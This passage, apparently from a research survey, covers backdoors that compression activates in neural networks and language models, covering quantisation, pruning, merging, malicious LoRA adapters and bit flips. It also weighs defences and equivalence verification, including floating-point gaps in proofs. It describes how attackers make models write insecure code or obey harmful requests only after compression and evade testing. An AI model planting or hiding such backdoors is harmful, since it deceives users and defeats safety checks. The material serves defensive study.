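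Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. Quantisation activated the harmful behaviour without any trigger in the prompt. They altered StarCoder-3b, a model that writes computer code, and tested it on tasks where four kinds of security flaw were possible. At full precision, the altered model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the original model, so a user might well have preferred it. After 8-bit quantisation, it wrote secure code only 2.8% of the time. Its scores on ordinary programming tests fell by only about 4 points.

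Safety training didn't prevent the attack. The researchers altered Phi-3, a safety-trained model, so that it mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers at full precision and 72.3% at 8 bits.

An attacker can adjust the weights more freely in some models than in others. Large weights widen the quantisation grid for their whole block, and Phi-2 has more of them than StarCoder-1b, so Phi-2's rounding intervals were almost twice as wide. The attack lowered Phi-2's rate of secure code by up to 80 percentage points, compared with 56 for StarCoder-1b. *Mind the Gap* (2025) later demonstrated an attack on GGUF, another widely used format for quantised models.

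### Pruning, merging and add-on files

Pruning can also activate a backdoor. Pruning rules are public, so an attacker can predict roughly which weights a user will remove. If those weights suppress a harmful behaviour, removing them activates it. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the three pruning methods available in vLLM.

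In one test, an altered version of Llama 3.1-8B complied with 2.0% of harmful requests before pruning, compared with 7.3% for the original model. After pruning removed the smallest 20% of each model's weights, the altered version complied with 92.3% and the original with 9.0%. Across all the models and pruning methods, the attack's success rates reached 95.7% for complying with harmful requests, 98.7% for refusing harmless ones and 99.5% for inserting a chosen word. The attack was less reliable with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. When SparseGPT removed 20% of Llama's weights, the attack inserted the word in only 9.1% of answers.

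All these attackers had to guess how the user would compress the model. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, removed most of that guesswork by building models whose harmful behaviour appears after quantisation, pruning or merging. Merging combines the weights of two models, usually to give one model the skills of both. The researchers tested all 156 combinations of four language models, three harmful behaviours and 13 kinds of change, and the attack succeeded more than 20% of the time in 137 of them. In the main experiments, which used two of the models, it succeeded at most 6% of the time before any change.

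One of the behaviours also required a trigger phrase. After 4-bit quantisation, the altered Llama model answered in Chinese 95% of the time when the prompt contained the phrase and never when it didn't. Testing the compressed model on ordinary prompts would not have exposed this backdoor.

The attack also worked after several types of compression that the researchers had not prepared for, with success rates of 96–99%. Mild compression often failed to activate it. These are the results for one altered Llama model, which was meant to insert a chosen word:

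| Compression | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation with GPTQ | 8 bits | 3% |
| | 4 bits | 16% |
| | 3 bits | 99% |
| | 2 bits | 59% |
| Pruning with Wanda | 10% of weights | 2% |
| | 20% | 47% |
| | 30% | 98% |
| | 50% | 98% |

The 4-bit figure is unusually low. GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to round, and the rate was 82–95% with three other sets of text.

An attacker can exploit compression without touching the model that the user compresses. Many users add a small file called a LoRA adapter to a large model to specialise it for a task without retraining all its weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built adapters that behave normally with the original model but change certain decisions when the model is quantised. One adapter was supposed to block requests about prohibited subjects. With the full-precision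 model, it wrongly passed 7.3% of them, the same share as the genuine adapter. With the 4-bit model, it passed between 48% and 94%, depending on the quantiser.

The other two adapters judged the mood of financial news and chose which software function to call. Across all three tasks and five quantisers, the success rate was 47.7–100% at 4 bits. At 8 bits it was only 12–16%, compared with 0–7% for the genuine adapters. The researchers did not need to know which quantiser the user would choose. For nine quantiser settings per task that they had left out of training, the success rate ranged from 25% to almost 100%.

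### How small a change can alter an answer

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest change to a network's weights that can change its answer to a given input. The last layer is the simplest case. Suppose it receives the values 3 and 4, and the winning class leads its rival by 1. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the winner's score by 0.5 and raise the rival's by 0.5. Adding 0.06 and 0.08 to the rival's two weights raises its score by

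3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5

and subtracting the same amounts from the winner's weights lowers its score by 0.5. The size of the whole change is the square root of the sum of the four squares, or about 0.141. Any smaller change leaves the winner ahead.

For an earlier layer, the theory works backwards from the scores to find how far that layer's output would have to move, then finds the smallest weight change that moves it that far. The exact formula applies only if the later layers are reversible near that input. ReLU often isn't, because it turns every negative number into the same zero. Evans and Tanner therefore also give a looser rule that covers most networks and changes to several layers at once. The class can change only if

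lead ≤ √2 · L · size of the weight change

where L is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights change. In the example, L is 5, the length of the list (3, 4), and √2 × 5 × 0.141 is 1, exactly the lead.

They tried the rule on a ResNet18 with a pruning-activated backdoor. On one image, the correct class led by 2.55 before pruning:

| Weights pruned | Largest loss of lead the rule allows | Actual lead after pruning |
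|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The rule excludes a change of class at 10%, and the class actually changes at 17%. The rule is very cautious between those points. At 16% it allows the lead to fall by almost 58, but the lead fell by only 1.32. The 10% limit is also only as reliable as the value of L, which Evans and Tanner estimated from how the scores respond to small weight changes.

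The theory helps explain why mild compression often leaves a backdoor dormant. A format that runs from −127 to 127 has steps about 18 times smaller than one that runs from −7 to 7, and its rounding errors are smaller by about the same factor. A much smaller lead is therefore enough to keep an answer from changing.

But no bit width is safe for every network, because the attacker builds the reference network and can influence both the lead and L. This is presumably how the attacks on ResNet18 and StarCoder-3b succeeded at 8 bits. The rule also applies to only one input at a time, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the lead on an image that contains it.

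Evans and Tanner also found that low-rank compression, which treats a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns and drops the weakest, can activate a backdoor. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, dropping the two weakest of the ten patterns in the last layer raised the attack's success rate from 10.1% to 96.2%. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point.

They also applied both calculations to Phi-2. The looser rule suggested that a layer could shrink from 2,560 patterns to about 2,100 without changing the outputs on their samples, and an approximate version of the exact formula suggested about 1,900. They present the approximate version as a way to find sensitive layers, not as a certificate.

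### Removing the backdoor

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. This pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, so the result is no longer exactly the network the attacker prepared. On an altered Phi-2, Egashira, Vero and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after 8-bit quantisation from 18.5% to 97.5%, without lowering the model's score on a programming test. The amount of noise matters, though. A tenth as much raised the share to only 32.6%, and ten times as much cut the programming score from 43.6% to 13.8%.

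Adding noise doesn't stop every attack. Hong and colleagues' image backdoor still worked almost every time at 8 bits after they added noise about as large as the rounding errors. Retraining all the layers on a small part of the original data removed the backdoor, but users who download a model often have neither the data nor the computing power to do this.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) replaces the random noise with a deliberate correction based on task arithmetic. Task arithmetic treats the difference between two sets of weights as a direction that represents a behaviour and can be added or subtracted. The paper's method, QVec, quantises the network once and calculates how far each weight moved. It then moves each original weight a chosen fraction of that distance in the opposite direction and quantises the network again.

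With a grid spacing of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.96 rounds up by 0.04 to 1.0. If the chosen fraction is one half, QVec lowers the weight by 0.02 to 0.94, which then rounds to 0.9. A weight of 0.99 moves only to 0.985 and still rounds to 1.0. QVec therefore changes the rounding of the weights that were furthest from their grid points. Their rounding errors grow, from 0.04 to 0.06 in this example, which may be why the method can harm normal performance.

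On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the Qu-ANTI-zation backdoor worked 97.5% of the time at 4 bits. Adding noise left the success rate at 97.3%, while QVec reduced it to 1.7% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. QVec reduced the success rate to nearly zero in most of the image experiments, but it remained as high as 18.2% in some 4-bit ones. In one case, every correction lowered accuracy too much, so QVec left the network unchanged and the backdoor in place.

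On the language model Gemma-2B, QVec cut the rate of planted keywords at 8 bits from 92.9% to 0.07%, the same rate as in the genuine model. It did less well against a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. In one 4-bit format, QVec cut refusals from 60.7% to 10.3%, while noise cut them to 3.7%.

QVec also chooses the strength of its correction partly by measuring how well the attack still works. Seo, Park and Park (2026) object that a defender usually doesn't know what the attack is, or whether there is one. Their method, ReQOR, runs harmless prompts through the quantised model and also gives each layer's input to the full-precision version of that layer. It finds the main ways the two outputs differ, then adds a small correction to the quantised layer that restores the full-precision result in those respects. This makes the compressed model behave more like the reference,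 whereas noise and QVec only change how the weights round.

Seo and colleagues compared the defences on nine combinations of attack and harmful behaviour. For each defence, the table gives the highest attack success rate across the nine and the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, relative to the undefended quantised model. QuantGuard adjusts how the weights round, and FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors.

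| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B: highest success | Qwen2.5-3B: MMLU | Gemma-2-2B: highest success | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | – | 100% | – |
| Noise (0.001) | 3.6% | −0.5 | 5.6% | −2.7 |
| QVec | 4.2% | −5.6 | 6.2% | −11.4 |
| QuantGuard | 3.8% | +0.4 | 63.0% | −0.3 |
| FlipGuard | 22.7% | −2.9 | 33.1% | −2.7 |
| ReQOR, full correction | 3.8% | +3.0 | 1.6% | +0.9 |
| ReQOR, small correction | 5.6% | +1.7 | 9.8% | +0.6 |

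The small correction needs only about 3.2% more memory. Noise does surprisingly well for such a simple method, but all nine combinations use related attacks that keep each weight within its rounding interval. A different attack plants a few extremely large weights, which stretch the grid so far that other weights round to zero. The older defences largely fail against it, probably because small adjustments can't move the zeroed weights far enough to round to anything else. ReQOR still works, but it relies on the full-precision model being harmless, so it would restore a backdoor that was already active in that model.

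Defences against pruning-activated backdoors are less developed. SparseGPT uses sample text to decide which weights to remove. When Egashira, Staab and colleagues gave it harmful requests paired with refusals, the attack's success rate on three models fell from 36–89% to below 4%. Scores on standard tests also fell by 3 to 4 points. The same approach made almost no difference with Wanda. Further training on refusals brought the attack's success rate close to zero after five steps, but training on general text did not help. A user would therefore need to know which behaviour to correct.

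The adapter attack was easier to remove. Li, Zhu and colleagues retrained each adapter on the quantised model with at most 256 trusted examples, which lowered the attack's average success rate to 5.9%, 0.5% and 0% on the three tasks. A defender has to repeat this retraining for each quantiser. The researchers also detected 99–100% of the attacks by running each adapter with both the original and the quantised model on the same labelled examples, but those examples included the kinds of input the attacker had targeted.

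### Changing the stored weights directly

In all these attacks, the harmful change comes from the user's own compression. An attacker can instead tamper with the compression software. Yang and colleagues say that QVec can't handle such tampering, but repeating the compression with a trusted copy of the software would expose it.

Bit-flip attacks come even later, when the finished network is in a device's memory. In one technique, RowHammer, the attacker accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing a few carefully chosen weights this way greatly reduced accuracy or planted a backdoor.

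Altering a few weights can be enough to change a network's behaviour, because flipping a bit can change a weight far more than rounding does. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 grid steps, while rounding normally moves it by half a step at most. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, one flip can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

Defences that adjust a network before or during quantisation can't prevent an attack that changes the weights in memory, because the reference network and the compressed file may both be clean. A hash of the file on disk would still match after the attack, so to detect the change, the device has to check the weights in memory while the network is in use.

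## What an equivalence certificate catches and misses when the change is malicious

An equivalence check compares two networks, so what it can reveal about a backdoor depends on which network contains an active one. The cases and gaps below come from reasoning about the definitions of soundness and equivalence, not from experiments. Published attacks serve as examples.

### A clean reference and a tampered copy

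Suppose an engineer sends a clean network to a contractor for compression, and the contractor plants a backdoor in the copy. On a triggered input, the two networks choose different classes. If such an input lies in the region the engineer wants to certify, Top-1 equivalence is false there, so a sound check may find a counterexample or run out of time, but it can't produce a certificate. The engineer doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, or even suspect that there is one.

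The counterexample may also reveal the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, makes this point about verifiers that search a single network for backdoors. When the solver compares two networks, it may instead return a harmless disagreement, because it stops at the first violation it finds. The engineer then has to exclude that input and search again.

A check that runs out of time has to count as a failure. Otherwise, an attacker could get a backdoor accepted by making the network hard to verify.

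If the contractor was only supposed to round the weights, comparing each weight with its original would be much faster than an equivalence check. An equivalence check is more useful when the contractor also retrained the network, because no simple rule then links the old weights to the new ones.

### A backdoor that compression activates

Suppose the attacker built the reference network and the engineer compresses it honestly. The reference passes its tests, and a check of the rounding passes too. An equivalence check can still catch the attack, because the attack works by making the two networks behave differently. No sound method can certify Top-1 equivalence on a region that contains a working trigger.

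In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) altered translation models with over a billion weights so that the Ukrainian version of a military radio message would swap friend and enemy. They measured no swaps at 16 bits, but after quantisation the swap rate reached 85.02%. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. The researchers conclude that testing the source model isn't enough. They suggest comparing it with the quantised model, but leave the design of such a detector to future work.

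Compilers can activate backdoors too. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack on six models and three compilers. The models behaved like clean ones before compilation, but afterwards the trigger worked every time, while behaviour on inputs without the trigger stayed the same.

The check works even if the reference network isn't clean, as long as that network behaves well on the triggered inputs. Seo and colleagues' repair method, ReQOR, relies on the same fact.

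Many of these attacks need no trigger, so comparing the two networks on ordinary samples would expose them quickly. A proof adds the most to this comparison when the harmful behaviour depends on a rare trigger.

### A backdoor in both networks

If the backdoor is active in both networks, the check passes, and the certificate guarantees that the backdoor survived compression. Under Top-1 equivalence, the altered network must output the attacker's class on every triggered input where the reference network does. Under ε-equivalence, the same holds whenever the attacker's class leads by at least 2ε in the reference network.

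Ordinary backdoors often survive changes to the network. Hong and colleagues planted them in 40 image classifiers, and quantisation changed the trigger's success rate by about 10 percentage points on average. A paper by He and colleagues cites research in which a backdoor persisted after engineers adapted the network to a new task. Yang and colleagues point out that backdoors already active at full precision need separate defences.

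The check can also fail because the change made the network safer. For example, if retraining removes a backdoor, the altered network will disagree with the original on triggered inputs.

### Changes after certification

A certificate applies to two particular sets of weights. Zhang and colleagues, who built BFAVerifier, give an example in which flipping a single bit afterwards changes the network's choice. Their small 4-bit network stores one weight as the code −1, which stands for about −0.14. For one input, its two output scores are 0 and −0.14, so it chooses the first class. Flipping the top bit of that weight changes the code to 7 and the weight to 1. The scores become 0 and 1, so the network chooses the second class. A certificate for the original weights would still be true, but it would not cover the altered weights the device is now running.

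Certifying every possible tampered version in advance is difficult. BFAVerifier can rule out harmful flips of a few bits. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers the case where many weights may vary at once within small intervals. The constraints then multiply unknown weights by unknown values, which the usual mixed-integer encodings can't express. Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs. Shrinking the intervals doesn't make it easier.

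Differences can also build up over a series of legitimate updates, because ε-equivalence isn't transitive, as *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* points out. If each version stays within 0.05 of the one before, the tenth update can be almost 0.5 away from the original, which is about half the range of the scores for ACAS Xu. An attacker who supplies the updates could change the network's behaviour gradually while every check passes. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. Top-1 equivalence doesn't have this problem as long as every check covers the same input region.

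### A trigger outside the certified region

The white square that Hong and colleagues used as a trigger can change a dark pixel by up to 255 grey levels, while a typical certified region lets each pixel vary by only a few. A thousand certificates for such regions could therefore all be correct without covering any photograph that contains the trigger.

A better choice of region would help. Suppose the square is 4 pixels wide and the photograph is 32 pixels wide, as in CIFAR-10. The engineer can let the 16 pixels in the square take any value and hold the rest fixed. With three colours per pixel, the region has 48 free inputs and contains every possible pattern in that square. The square can be in any of 841 positions. If the backdoor works on 96% of photographs, the chance that it fails on all of five unrelated ones is about one in ten million, so five photographs at each position, or 4,205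 regions, would be enough for triggers of this shape.

It isn't clear that current tools could complete those proofs, since CEG4N finished with ten free pixels but not with 784.

Attackers also have many alternatives to a small square. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes triggers that add a reflection, slightly warp the picture or blend a faint pattern into all of it. Others use a different pattern for each image. One method learns a trigger only 1/1000 to 1/200 the size of the input, which might fall inside an ordinary small region. A region built around a square would miss most of the other triggers. Some triggers, such as those in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), depend on the machine's arithmetic and aren't in the input at all.

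### A tolerance that hides a changed decision

In the earlier alarm example, the attacker's reference network computes 1.96 · ReLU(0.96x), and rounding turns it into 2.0 · ReLU(1.0x). The alarm sounds when the output exceeds 1.9. For x between 0 and 1, the two outputs differ by 0.1184x, so the networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.12. But the reference network never sets off the alarm in this range, while the altered one sets it off for every x above 0.95.

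A smaller ε would catch this pair. In general, ε-equivalence lets an attacker change the top class only on inputs where the reference network's top class leads by less than 2ε. This is a real restriction on someone who tampers with a copy of a clean network, but a weaker one on someone who builds the reference, because they can train it to have a small lead whenever the trigger is present.

The engineer could compare the networks' decisions instead of their scores, but non-malicious rounding also changes decisions. In the original example, where the reference network is 1.96 · ReLU(1.04x), the two networks disagree about the alarm for x between about 0.932 and 0.95.

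The runtime check described earlier offers some protection, because the device can refuse to act when the altered network's lead is below 2ε.

### Low confidence in the reference network

Suppose δ is 0.9, and on triggered inputs the reference network chooses the right class with 60% confidence. The altered network could choose the attacker's class with 99% confidence, and a δ-Top-1 equivalence certificate would still hold.

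A clean reference network will probably stay confident when a small square covers a corner of the picture, so the certificate would cover many inputs with this trigger. But an attacker who trains the reference network can make it unsure about those inputs, so that the certificate doesn't cover them. Measuring the network's confidence on recorded data wouldn't reveal this, because the recordings don't contain the trigger.

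Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the property relies on the network's confidence. They point to research on training networks whose confidence matches how often they are right, but an attacker has no reason to train the network that way.

Running the check again with the two networks swapped would close much of this gap. The second certificate would require agreement wherever the altered network is confident, so the altered network's answer at 99% confidence would be a counterexample. A deployed device can measure the altered network's confidence, so it could also check whether each answer meets the threshold. The attacker could still plant wrong answers with low confidence, but the device could be programmed not to act on them.

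### Telling malice from ordinary error

Pairs of networks that nobody has tampered with often fail equivalence checks. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* compares two digit classifiers trained on the same data, one with a single hidden layer of ten neurons and the other with two such layers. The solver took 41 seconds to find an input that the two networks classified differently.

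Hong and colleagues' results show that the amount of damage isn't a reliable sign of an attack either. The table gives the accuracy of clean networks and of networks built to fail after quantisation. Random guessing on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, would score about 0.5%.

| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, clean | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 84.7% |
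| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, attacked | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet, clean | 42.4% | 41.7% | 35.6% | 21.3% | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet, attacked | 42.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 1.6% |

The attacks are obvious at 8 bits, but at 4 bits ordinary quantisation damages MobileNetV2 almost as much as the attack does. The engineer therefore needs a control, such as a clean network of the same design, compressed with the same settings and put through the same check.

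Individual counterexamples can also help show whether a change was malicious, because ordinary errors should cluster where the reference network's output is close to the decision threshold. In the honest alarm pair, the networks disagree only where that output is within 0.04 of the threshold, while in the attacked pair they disagree as far as 0.11 from it.

A backdoor should also produce counterexamples that have something in common. The engineer can copy the unusual part of one counterexample onto other images and count how many the altered network then puts in the same class. Grouping errors by class helps too. In another attack by Hong and colleagues, quantizing a ResNet18 to 8 bits cut its accuracy on one class from 98.9% to 0%, while its accuracy on the other nine rose slightly.

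None of these clues proves intent. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* examined 100 real-world models and found triggers in 31 of them that nobody had planted. Small numerical differences from compilation were enough to make these triggers work.

A search method can make a clean network appear to have a backdoor. Wurm constructs a clean network whose real inputs can only be 0 or 1. A search that also tries values in between finds that 0.5 always produces the target class. The engineer can avoid this false evidence by searching only values that the real input can take, such as whole grey levels.

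Intent hardly matters when deciding whether to deploy the network, since an attacker can exploit an accidental trigger as easily as a planted one, but it matters more when deciding whether to trust the supplier again.

### Undetectable backdoors and the need for a trusted reference

Without a trusted reference, an engineer would have to find the backdoor by examining a single network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that this can be practically impossible. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves loans. The company could then tell applicants, for a fee, which small details to change to guarantee approval, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

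One construction adds a digital signature check to an existing network. The network treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Only someone with the attacker's private key can produce a valid signature. Without the key, even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two networks differ.

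This also limits equivalence checking. The networks differ, so a sound method can't certify them as equivalent on a region that contains validly signed inputs. But finding a counterexample would mean forging a signature, so the check will almost certainly run out of time. Comparing the structure of the two networks is more promising, because the signature check needs extra neurons and the construction doesn't hide them. An engineer who has only the backdoored network can't make that comparison.

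Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but standard retraining never changes its weights. An engineer who retrained such a network to remove a backdoor would get an identical network back, and it would pass even a check for exact equality.

Their other constructions hide the backdoor from someone who has both the weights and the training data. They apply to simple networks that start with a layer of random weights, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

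Here the bank has no clean original to compare with. It could train its own network with new random numbers, but two honestly trained networks also disagree on many inputs, so a failed equivalence check would be weak evidence of tampering. The bank has to trust how the company trained the reference. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one option, in which the bank supplies the random numbers and the company proves that it followed the agreed training procedure. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training.

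*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. The backdoor is a secret list of numbers. Adding it to any input produces a very different input with almost the same output. An altered network certified as equivalent would still have this backdoor. If the two outputs differ by at most 0.01 in the reference network and ε is 0.05, they differ by less than 0.11 in the altered one.

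These results don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the earlier constructions have only one hidden layer, and that in one of them, people without the key can find inputs at least as harmful as the attacker's. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant the backdoor only through the labels of training examples, as most published attacks on language models do. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too.

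Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, both the attacker and the defender succeeded. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. Counterexamples from an equivalence check could give a defender some of the examples they need. But the proof requires inputs picked at random, and a solver doesn't pick them that way, so the counterexamples might not be representative.

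### The case for and against equivalence checking as a security tool

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* gives security threats as one reason to check equivalence. The check is meant to show that a network replaced to better resist manipulated inputs otherwise behaves as before. The paper doesn't propose using the check to detect tampering, and none of its experiments involves a backdoor. Even for the intended use, the certified region has to leave out the inputs that fooled the original, because the new network is supposed to behave differently there.

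The best argument for using equivalence checks against backdoors is that a reference network simplifies the problem. To find a trigger in one network, a verifier must determine whether some patch sends every input carrying it to the attacker's class. With a well-behaved reference, it only has to determine whether the two networks disagree on some input. Wurm proves that the single-network problem belongs to a complexity class that most computer scientists consider harder. If they are right, no method that makes a reasonable number of calls to an ordinary verifier can always solve it. This is a worst-case result, and tools can still handle some cases. Wurm cites one by Pham and Sun that certifies that no patch of a given shape reaches a given success rate.

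A certificate could also extend the results of other security tests to a compressed network. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five backdoor defences at three levels of precision. At 4 bits, the detector Neural Cleanse still worked on traffic signs but failed completely on CIFAR-10. An engineer could run the detector on the full-precision network, where it works better, and use a Top-1 equivalence certificate to apply the result to the compressed version. The result would hold only within the certified region, and only if the detector was right about the full-precision network.

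The strongest objection is that networks compressed without malicious intent fail the check too. An engineer who keeps getting counterexamples from these networks will be tempted to raise ε or δ, or shrink the region, until they pass. Each change also makes the check easier for an attacker to pass, and an attacker who knows the final settings can train a backdoored network that satisfies them.

Scale is another problem. StarCoder-3b, one of the language models that attackers have altered, has over a hundred times as many weights as the largest networks in the equivalence proofs described earlier. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* also concludes that formal verification doesn't yet scale to large models.

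Simpler methods, such as hashes and weight-by-weight checks, cover many of the same threats. A directed search for inputs on which the two versions disagree may be enough to catch a compression-activated backdoor, and it works on much larger networks than equivalence proofs do. Equivalence proofs have the clearest advantage when an engineer compresses a small network from an outside supplier and a rare trigger could cause serious harm.

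### An experiment that could settle the question

A limited search found no study that ran an equivalence verifier on a backdoored pair of networks. The experiment looks feasible because the attacks are public and tools such as VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN can compare small digit classifiers.

Researchers could train several dozen classifiers for each of these conditions:

- **Control:** a clean reference, honestly compressed
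- **Tampering:** a clean reference and a compressed copy with a planted backdoor
- **Activation:** a reference whose backdoor becomes active when honestly compressed
- **Survival:** a reference whose backdoor is active before and after compression

An experiment would check each pair of original and altered networks on small regions around test images and on regions where every pixel in a square can take any value. It would test ε-equivalence, Top-1 equivalence and δ-Top-1 equivalence in both directions. Random sampling and a gradient-guided search should get the same computing time as the verifier, to show whether the proofs add anything. Some of the attackers should know the regions and thresholds in advance and train against them.

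The most important result would be how often the clean pairs pass on regions large enough to contain the trigger. If most of them pass and the tampered and newly activated backdoors don't, equivalence checking would be a practical defence for networks of that size. If the clean pairs fail or time out just as often, a failed check would be almost no evidence of tampering. If the directed search finds every backdoor before the verifier does, the proofs would be useful mainly for showing that the pairs that passed have no trigger in the certified regions.

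## Whether a proof holds for the program that runs

A verifier that catches every backdoor under exact arithmetic can still miss one that depends on the machine's arithmetic. Most verifiers assume that networks calculate with exact real numbers, but devices store each number in a limited number of bits and round after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. Differential verification makes this assumption for both networks. An equivalence certificate that is correct for two mathematical functions can therefore be wrong for the programs that compute them.

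### The order of addition

Double precision, the standard 64-bit format, keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 10^16, the numbers it can store are 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

A neuron with a thousand inputs adds a thousand products, and the order of addition varies with the hardware and the software library. ONNX, the network file format used in the verification competition, doesn't necessarily fix this order, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

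For ε-equivalence, the effect is easy to express. Let E be the most that rounding can move any output of the reference program in the certified region, and E′ the same for the altered program. If the two functions differ by less than ε, the two programs differ by less than

ε + E + E′

In the small example pair, with x between 0 and 1, the functions differ by at most 0.0384. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the reference output by less than a millionth and doesn't change the altered output, because multiplying by 1 and by 2 is exact. The programs therefore also differ by less than ε = 0.04.

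Top-1 equivalence has no such slack, because the verifier only has to prove that the right class leads by more than zero. Any rounding error could reverse a small enough lead.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes the theoretical network, which computes in exact arithmetic, from the deployed network, whose output depends on the machine and may vary between runs. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the theoretical network's output, and practically sound if they always contain the deployed network's output.

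Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each value, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. This makes them theoretically sound, but their proofs can still fail for the program that runs, as the sum above shows. A verifier that computes 10^16 − 10^16 first gets exactly 0, then adds 1 and returns 1 as both limits. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but a device that adds in the other order outputs 0.

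An attacker can use such a sum as a switch. The paper's adversarial networks change their behaviour depending on features of the environment, such as the order or precision of the additions. All the verifiers in its experiments, including several well-known ones, were vulnerable. If the reference and the altered network both contain the switch, even a proof that the two functions are identical doesn't rule out different behaviour on a server and a phone.

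### Early evidence from robustness proofs

The problem was already known for single networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its class. They then used the verifier to find a permitted version of the image on which the correct class's lead was close to its minimum. Finally, they changed that version's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors caused the network to assign it to another class.

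They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the same network, and showed that the verifier's claim was false in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd, a fast convolution method that had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

### Verifying the code itself

One response is to verify the program instead of the mathematical function. Software verifiers can analyse C code and follow the rounding of each operation, so they can detect effects that a proof about real numbers would miss. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), always increases with x in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

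Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems with known answers. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

| Type of code | Problems | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
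| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small networks built for the test | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Networks from the verification competition | 331 | 0–3% | 0% |

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, reported ten false properties as proved. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, and also the most incorrect ones, 121. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten others wrong, and its 2026 version solved only 114, with no errors.

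The largest networks in the benchmark had about 170,000 parameters, and CBMC was the only tool to solve any of the competition problems. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers couldn't even prove that two matrix multiplication algorithms were equivalent once the inputs exceeded 10 × 10 × 10. Proving equivalence at the level of the code is therefore possible in principle, but far beyond current tools for most networks that engineers compress.

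The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how often the choice of arithmetic matters. Manino and colleagues translated competition problems into C, and 208 of these problems had known counterexamples. For two of the 208, no known counterexample worked in the C version.

### What counts as a counterexample

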